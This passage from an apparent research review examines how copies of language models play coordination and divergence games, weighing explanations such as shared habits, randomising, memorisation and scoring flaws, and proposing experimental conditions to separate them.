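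In the city game, telling models that they faced a copy had little effect on average. This may differ from the game with the light because the best response in the city game is to choose at random, which works however the copy plays. With the light, a copy helps only if it follows the same convention, and GPT-5.2 seems to have played as if it shared a convention with its copy when it didn't.

More reasoning doesn't reliably fix this. When told to reason for longer, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 paid to reveal the animal more often, while Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini coordinated less well. GPT-5.6 Sol revealed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

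Even an order that seems obvious can be ambiguous. When models wrote programs to play the game, many matched the options alphabetically, but some put "on" before "off" while others treated off as 0 and on as 1. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German. A rule that gives the first item to the first player could therefore fail if the players order the items differently.

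Hayler and colleagues propose adding a short set of principles to every player's prompt. Their handwritten version tells models to avoid arbitrary conventions, including role assignments they could just as well reverse. With this advice, models consistently paid to reveal the animal. The failure rate fell in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five of nine for GPT-5.2.

In a divergence game, this advice rules out the fixed roles that copies need, because the players could always swap them. The game also has no safe option, even for a lower reward, so the players must rely on chance. When Yuan and colleagues tried the same advice on DivvyBench, the copies succeeded in only 57.3% of Competitive episodes. The advice makes more sense for agents from different developers, who might choose opposite conventions. A developer who runs all the copies can write in the prompt that player 1 takes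 the first item and player 2 the second.

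## What does a divergence score show about strategic reasoning?

Two copies of a model that know their player numbers can differ every time by following a simple rule, and two people can do it just because they grew up in different places. In neither case does a player have to think about the other. A bad score is just as hard to interpret. In the main experiment, agreement between copies fell from 58% when they picked freely to 27% when the reward was for differing, and this fits at least four explanations:

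- The models understand the reward and respond to it.
- They work out a good plan but can't carry it out.
- They replace one shared habit with another.
- They reason well enough, but lose because they are playing against themselves.

More than one of these may be true of the same model.

### A fairer comparison with people

In percentage points, the models responded to the reward about three times as strongly as people did. But people agreed only 14% of the time to begin with, so their rate couldn't have fallen by 31 points. The last column shows the fall as a share of the starting rate, calculated from the averages that Ballestero and colleagues published:

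| | Picking | Divergence | Fall in points | Fall as a share of picking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 3.5% | 10.5 | 75% |
| Two copies of the same model | 58% | 27% | 31 | 53% |
| Two different models | 37% | 9% | 28 | 76% |

The last row, which pairs different models, is the closest parallel to pairs of people, since two people are also different players. These model pairs cut their agreement by as large a share as people did. They ended at 9%, compared with 3.5% for people, because they started higher. If they had started at 14%, as people did, the same proportional fall would have taken them to about 3.4%.

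Some models also responded more strongly than the average for copies. DeepSeek-R1 reduced its self-agreement by 83% and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 80%, both larger reductions than people achieved. GPT-4o's self-agreement fell by only 28%, and Gemma 3 27B's rose slightly.

The size of the gap between people and copies depends on how it is measured. Identical players who spread their choices as evenly as possible would still agree about 1.8% of the time on these questions. People removed 86% of the agreement above that minimum, and copies removed 55%. The gap is smaller when measured in odds, where the odds of a match fell by a factor of 4.5 for people and 3.7 for copies. None of these measures separates the improvement that came from thinking about the other player from the improvement that came from the instruction to think thoroughly.

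Comparing only the final scores is also misleading because people can give different answers without trying to. The people in the picking condition didn't know about any game, yet pairs of them gave different answers 86% of the time. Copies of a model that were trying to differ did so 73% of the time. Similarly, if colleagues who were all born in different cities each named their birthplace, they would win every round of a divergence game that nobody had told them about.

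### Four ways to get a low agreement rate

Suppose a question has ten possible answers, so that two players choosing at random agree 10% of the time. In this invented example, all four kinds of player do at least that well in the divergence game:

| | Picking | Coordination | Divergence | Divergence against an exact copy, without player numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at random, whatever the goal | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
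| Large group with ten equally common favourites, each member always giving their own | 10% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Works out that it should choose at random | 60% | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| Uses player numbers to divide up the answers | 60% | 95% | 0% | 60% |

The divergence column doesn't distinguish between chance, varied tastes and deliberate randomising. The player that uses numbers also ranks first in that column, even though it returns to its usual favourites when the numbers are removed.

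The other columns matter because models with similar divergence rates can respond differently to the goal. Among the real models, DeepSeek-R1 and the smallest DeepSeek model had almost the same divergence rate, at 11% and 12%. But when the goal was to match, R1's copies agreed 75% of the time and the small model's copies only 39%. R1's answers changed much more with the goal, so its 11% is better evidence that it used the rule.

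### Shared habits or thoughts about the other player?

Good scores in matching games raise the same doubt. In the informal forum test mentioned earlier, five models from different companies earned points for matching. One reader objected that the models were only echoing patterns they had all learned from similar text, not thinking about each other. The reply quoted Claude's reasoning, in which it described the task as a coordination game and looked for a "Schelling point", a term the prompt hadn't used.

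Claude had clearly recognised the game, but it might have given the same answer anyway. A model asked for a European capital could easily say Paris without any reason to match. One check, also suggested in the reply, is to ask the same questions without mentioning scores or other models.

Ballestero and colleagues included a condition like this, and the results for one of their questions are good evidence against the objection. When asked for any positive number, the models gave 7 in 37.2% of their answers and 1 in only 5.8%. When they had to match, 78.8% of their answers were 1. If they had only been repeating a shared favourite, their most common answer would still have been 7.

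Such evidence is harder to find in a divergence game, because a shared habit can take effect after the model has read the goal. A model may turn "choose a different city" into "name an unusual city" and then give its standard answer to that request. It has then responded to the reward without considering what the other player will say. Researchers could test for this by asking for an unusual city without mentioning a game. If Kyoto and Ulaanbaatar came up as often as they do in the game, the reward probably acted only as a request for something unusual.

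A change of habit can't be the whole explanation, because swapping one fixed answer for another leaves the agreement rate unchanged. Gemma 3 27B may have done only this, but the other 15 models' answers also became more varied. Their new favourite answers help to explain why their agreement rates stayed so far above the minimum.

### Does sameness excuse the models?

Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the failures in their payoff-table games to the players being copies of the same model. They add that knowing it is playing a copy hurts a model when the two have to choose differently. The low agreement between different models on the open questions fits the first claim.

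But identical players can still succeed. Sinishaw and colleagues refer to superrationality, the idea that a player who knows the other player reasons identically can predict the other's move from their own reasoning. In a divergence game, this reasoning leads a player to choose at random, so knowing that the other player is a copy should help.

The prompt in the main experiment on open questions didn't mention a copy of the model. If a model expected its partner to be a different one, it had less reason to randomise, so the 9% agreement between different models is a fairer measure of its plan than the 27% between copies. When the prompt did mention a copy, average agreement fell by only 2 points. Although copies choose the same answers because they are the same model, that doesn't explain why they kept doing so after the prompt mentioned a copy.

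The models may have known what to do but been unable to do it. Telling them to pick at random from their own lists removed about 60% of the avoidable agreement between copies, but that prompt gave them the strategy, so the result doesn't show whether they already knew it.

Researchers could separate planning from execution by testing four versions of the divergence prompt: the original, one that adds advice to choose at random, one that gives each copy of the model its own random number, and one that does both. If the number alone were enough to make the answers diverge, the models probably had the right plan but lacked a source of randomness. If the advice alone were enough, they could randomise but hadn't thought of it. The number might also vary the answers just by making the prompts different, so the researchers would have to check whether the models used it in their reasoning.

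### Are the models only remembering?

Models are trained on a lot of game theory, so a good result could come from memory. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg raised this objection to experiments in which pairs of models from a larger population chose names and earned a reward for matching. Eventually the whole population used the same name. Barrie and Törnberg showed a model the prompt and asked whether it recognised the setup, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. The model labelled the setup a coordination game, recommended repeating the successful choice and predicted rapid agreement.

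Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the original experiments, respond in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that this knowledge doesn't determine which of several equivalent names a model should choose. If every pair had kept its first successful name, as the model recommended, the population would have stayed split between different names. The researchers also asked several models whether the prompt described one opponent or a whole population, and the models always answered one opponent. Most published versions of this game involve populations, so the models don't seem to have been reproducing those studies.

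Only part of this defence applies to divergence games. The payoffs are the same for every city, but a model's training makes some cities likelier answers than others. Memorized material could also raise or lower the score. A model that has memorized the textbook solution will try to choose at random, which should raise it. If a model has memorized stock examples of obscure capitals, it and its copies will all answer Ulaanbaatar, which should lower it.

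*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) makes another argument that models reason, based on tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had presumably read the same literature but played in very different styles, which the researchers take as strong evidence that they weren't reciting it. But differences in style are weak evidence of reasoning, because they can also come from habit. Different models often name different cities, for example, even when the task involves no strategy.

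A more direct test is to disguise a familiar game without changing its structure. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models played reworded versions of tic-tac-toe and Nim. In one version of tic-tac-toe, a Gemini 3.1 model recognised the game in only a quarter of its reasoning texts but still played almost perfectly. Labels mattered much more in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026). The larger models cooperated nearly every time in a prisoner's dilemma with moves named Cooperate and Defect. When the researchers renamed the moves Circle and Square, all four models switched to an erratic mixture of the two.

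Researchers can also generate games that no model has seen. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) trained models on new payoff tables with two or three actions per player, then tested them on tables with five to seven. One training method raised the success rate from 2% to 61%. The initial 2% suggests that a model can do well on famous games without being able to calculate an equilibrium.

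The strongest recent models may not have this weakness. For *GENSTRAT* (2026), researchers generated 50 games and solved 27 of them exactly. In those 27, GPT-6 Astra chose an optimal move in 99.1% of its decisions. If such a model has trouble choosing differently, a general lack of strategic ability is therefore a less plausible explanation. But nobody seems to have given Astra the 12 open questions, and its copies might all choose Q even if it plays other games well.

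### An audit of game-based tests

A sensible game can still produce a meaningless score. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) re-examined their own earlier results from 1,855 games that seven models played in February 2026.

One of the games was Say the Same Thing. Two players start with different words, and in each round both choose a new word at the same time, until they choose the same one or reach 20 rounds. Pairs that match sooner score higher, but both players always receive the same score. The rating system compared the two players in each game, so it counted every game as a draw and gave every model exactly 1500 points. The first version of the paper described the identical ratings as a sign that the models had solved the task. The task was easy, since pairs matched in 99.6% of the 264 games with no faulty records, but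 the ratings would have been the same however badly the models had played.

In a divergence game, both players succeed or fail together, so the result doesn't show which of them played well. If GPT-4o says Paris and DeepSeek-R1 says Lima, both succeed. Researchers can still compare models by pairing each with the same set of partners, but the ranking then depends on who the partners are. For example, a model that always says Tokyo gets a perfect score if its partners all say Ulaanbaatar.

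Missing answers caused more trouble. Pechon-Elkins and Chun limited each response to 1,024 tokens, and models that reasoned at length often reached the limit before answering. The software then filled in a move. In the prisoner's dilemma it recorded a betrayal, so Kimi K2, which returned an empty answer 78% of the time, appeared to time its betrayals strategically. In an auction it filled in the equilibrium bid, which made a model that hadn't answered look like a perfect player.

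If missing answers in a divergence game were all replaced with the same city, they would look like constant agreement, while random replacements would look like ideal play. Excluding missing answers is safer but can still affect the results. Across their experiments, Ballestero and colleagues excluded about 2% of all answers but 9% of those from Phi-4's reasoning version. If 9% of that model's divergence answers were also missing, and none of them would have matched any other answer, its agreement rate would have been about 20% instead of 24%.

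The audit also shows how an average can hide the wrong strategy. In a bluffing game, each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one, and the other player can challenge the claim. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated, players always bluff with a 1 or a 2 and never with a 3, so they bluff two-thirds of the time when they hold one of those three numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed at a similar overall rate with those numbers (73%), but it bluffed most often with a 3 (88%), followed by a 2 (82%) and a 1 (about 50%).

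For every model with reliable data, a fixed bluffing rate fitted to that model predicted new games at least as well as any of the strategic theories. A divergence score needs a similar comparison with simple habits, such as each player always naming its own favourite.

### A test that could separate the explanations

No single score can separate all these explanations, but a set of conditions could. The table shows what each would help to exclude:

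| Condition | Explanation it helps to exclude |
|---|---|
| Picking, with the same instruction to think thoroughly | The answers were already varied, or longer reasoning made them so |
| A request for an unusual answer, with no game | The reward works only as a request for something unusual |
| Pairs of copies and pairs of different models | Different habits produced a good score, or identical ones a bad score |
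| Comparison with random choice | The number of options alone produced the score |
| Open questions and closed lists of meaningless labels | Stock examples of obscure things caused the collisions |
| Prompts with and without player numbers | The players relied on roles |
| Several wordings of the same rules | The result came from one phrase or from recognising a familiar game |

The prompt in the picking condition should also mention the other player and offer a reward for any valid answer, so that only the rule for earning the reward differs between conditions.

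Choosing one model from each company may not provide much variety among the partners. In *GENSTRAT*, models of similar ability gave the same answer to identical prompts more often than models from the same company did. A good set of partners would therefore include both weak and strong models.

If copies with supposedly identical prompts do better than random choice by more than chance would explain, something must distinguish them, such as a player number that the researchers overlooked. Detecting this takes many runs. Suppose a model answers Q half the time and spreads its other answers evenly over the remaining letters. Its true agreement rate is 26%, but an estimate from 50 answers would typically be off by about 7 percentage points. Averaging over 12 similar questions reduces the error to about 2 points, so 50 runs may be enough for an overall score but not for comparing individual questions.

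With closed lists, both copies should see the options in the same order, and that order should change between trials. Using the same order for both keeps the copies in identical positions, and changing it between trials shows whether they favour the first item. In a game where two players must pick the same lever, Hayler and colleagues shuffle the levers separately for each player so that they can't succeed by both choosing lever 1. Separate shuffles would make a one-off divergence game useless as a test, because two players who both chose "lever 1" would unknowingly be choosing levers at random, and every model would match the random-choice rate on average.

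Repeating the test with several wordings matters because wording can affect some models much more than others. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described their bluffing game to two models in three ways and had each model play against itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 58% to 59% of the time with all three descriptions. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time with the original story and at least 65% of the time with the two plainer versions. Only the original used the word "bluff", so the story may not have caused the difference. A researcher who tried only one wording could have concluded either that GPT-4o-mini rarely bluffs or that it usually does, depending on the wording.

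These conditions still don't show directly whether a model considers its opponent. To test that, researchers could keep the rules the same and change only the description of the other player. One prompt would say that the other player always names Tokyo, another that it always names an obscure city, and a third that it is a copy of the model reading the same prompt. A model with a fixed habit, such as saying Ulaanbaatar whenever it has to differ, would give the same answer to all three. A model that reasons about the other player would avoid Tokyo in the first case, could safely name it in the second, and would spread its answers as widely as possible in the third.
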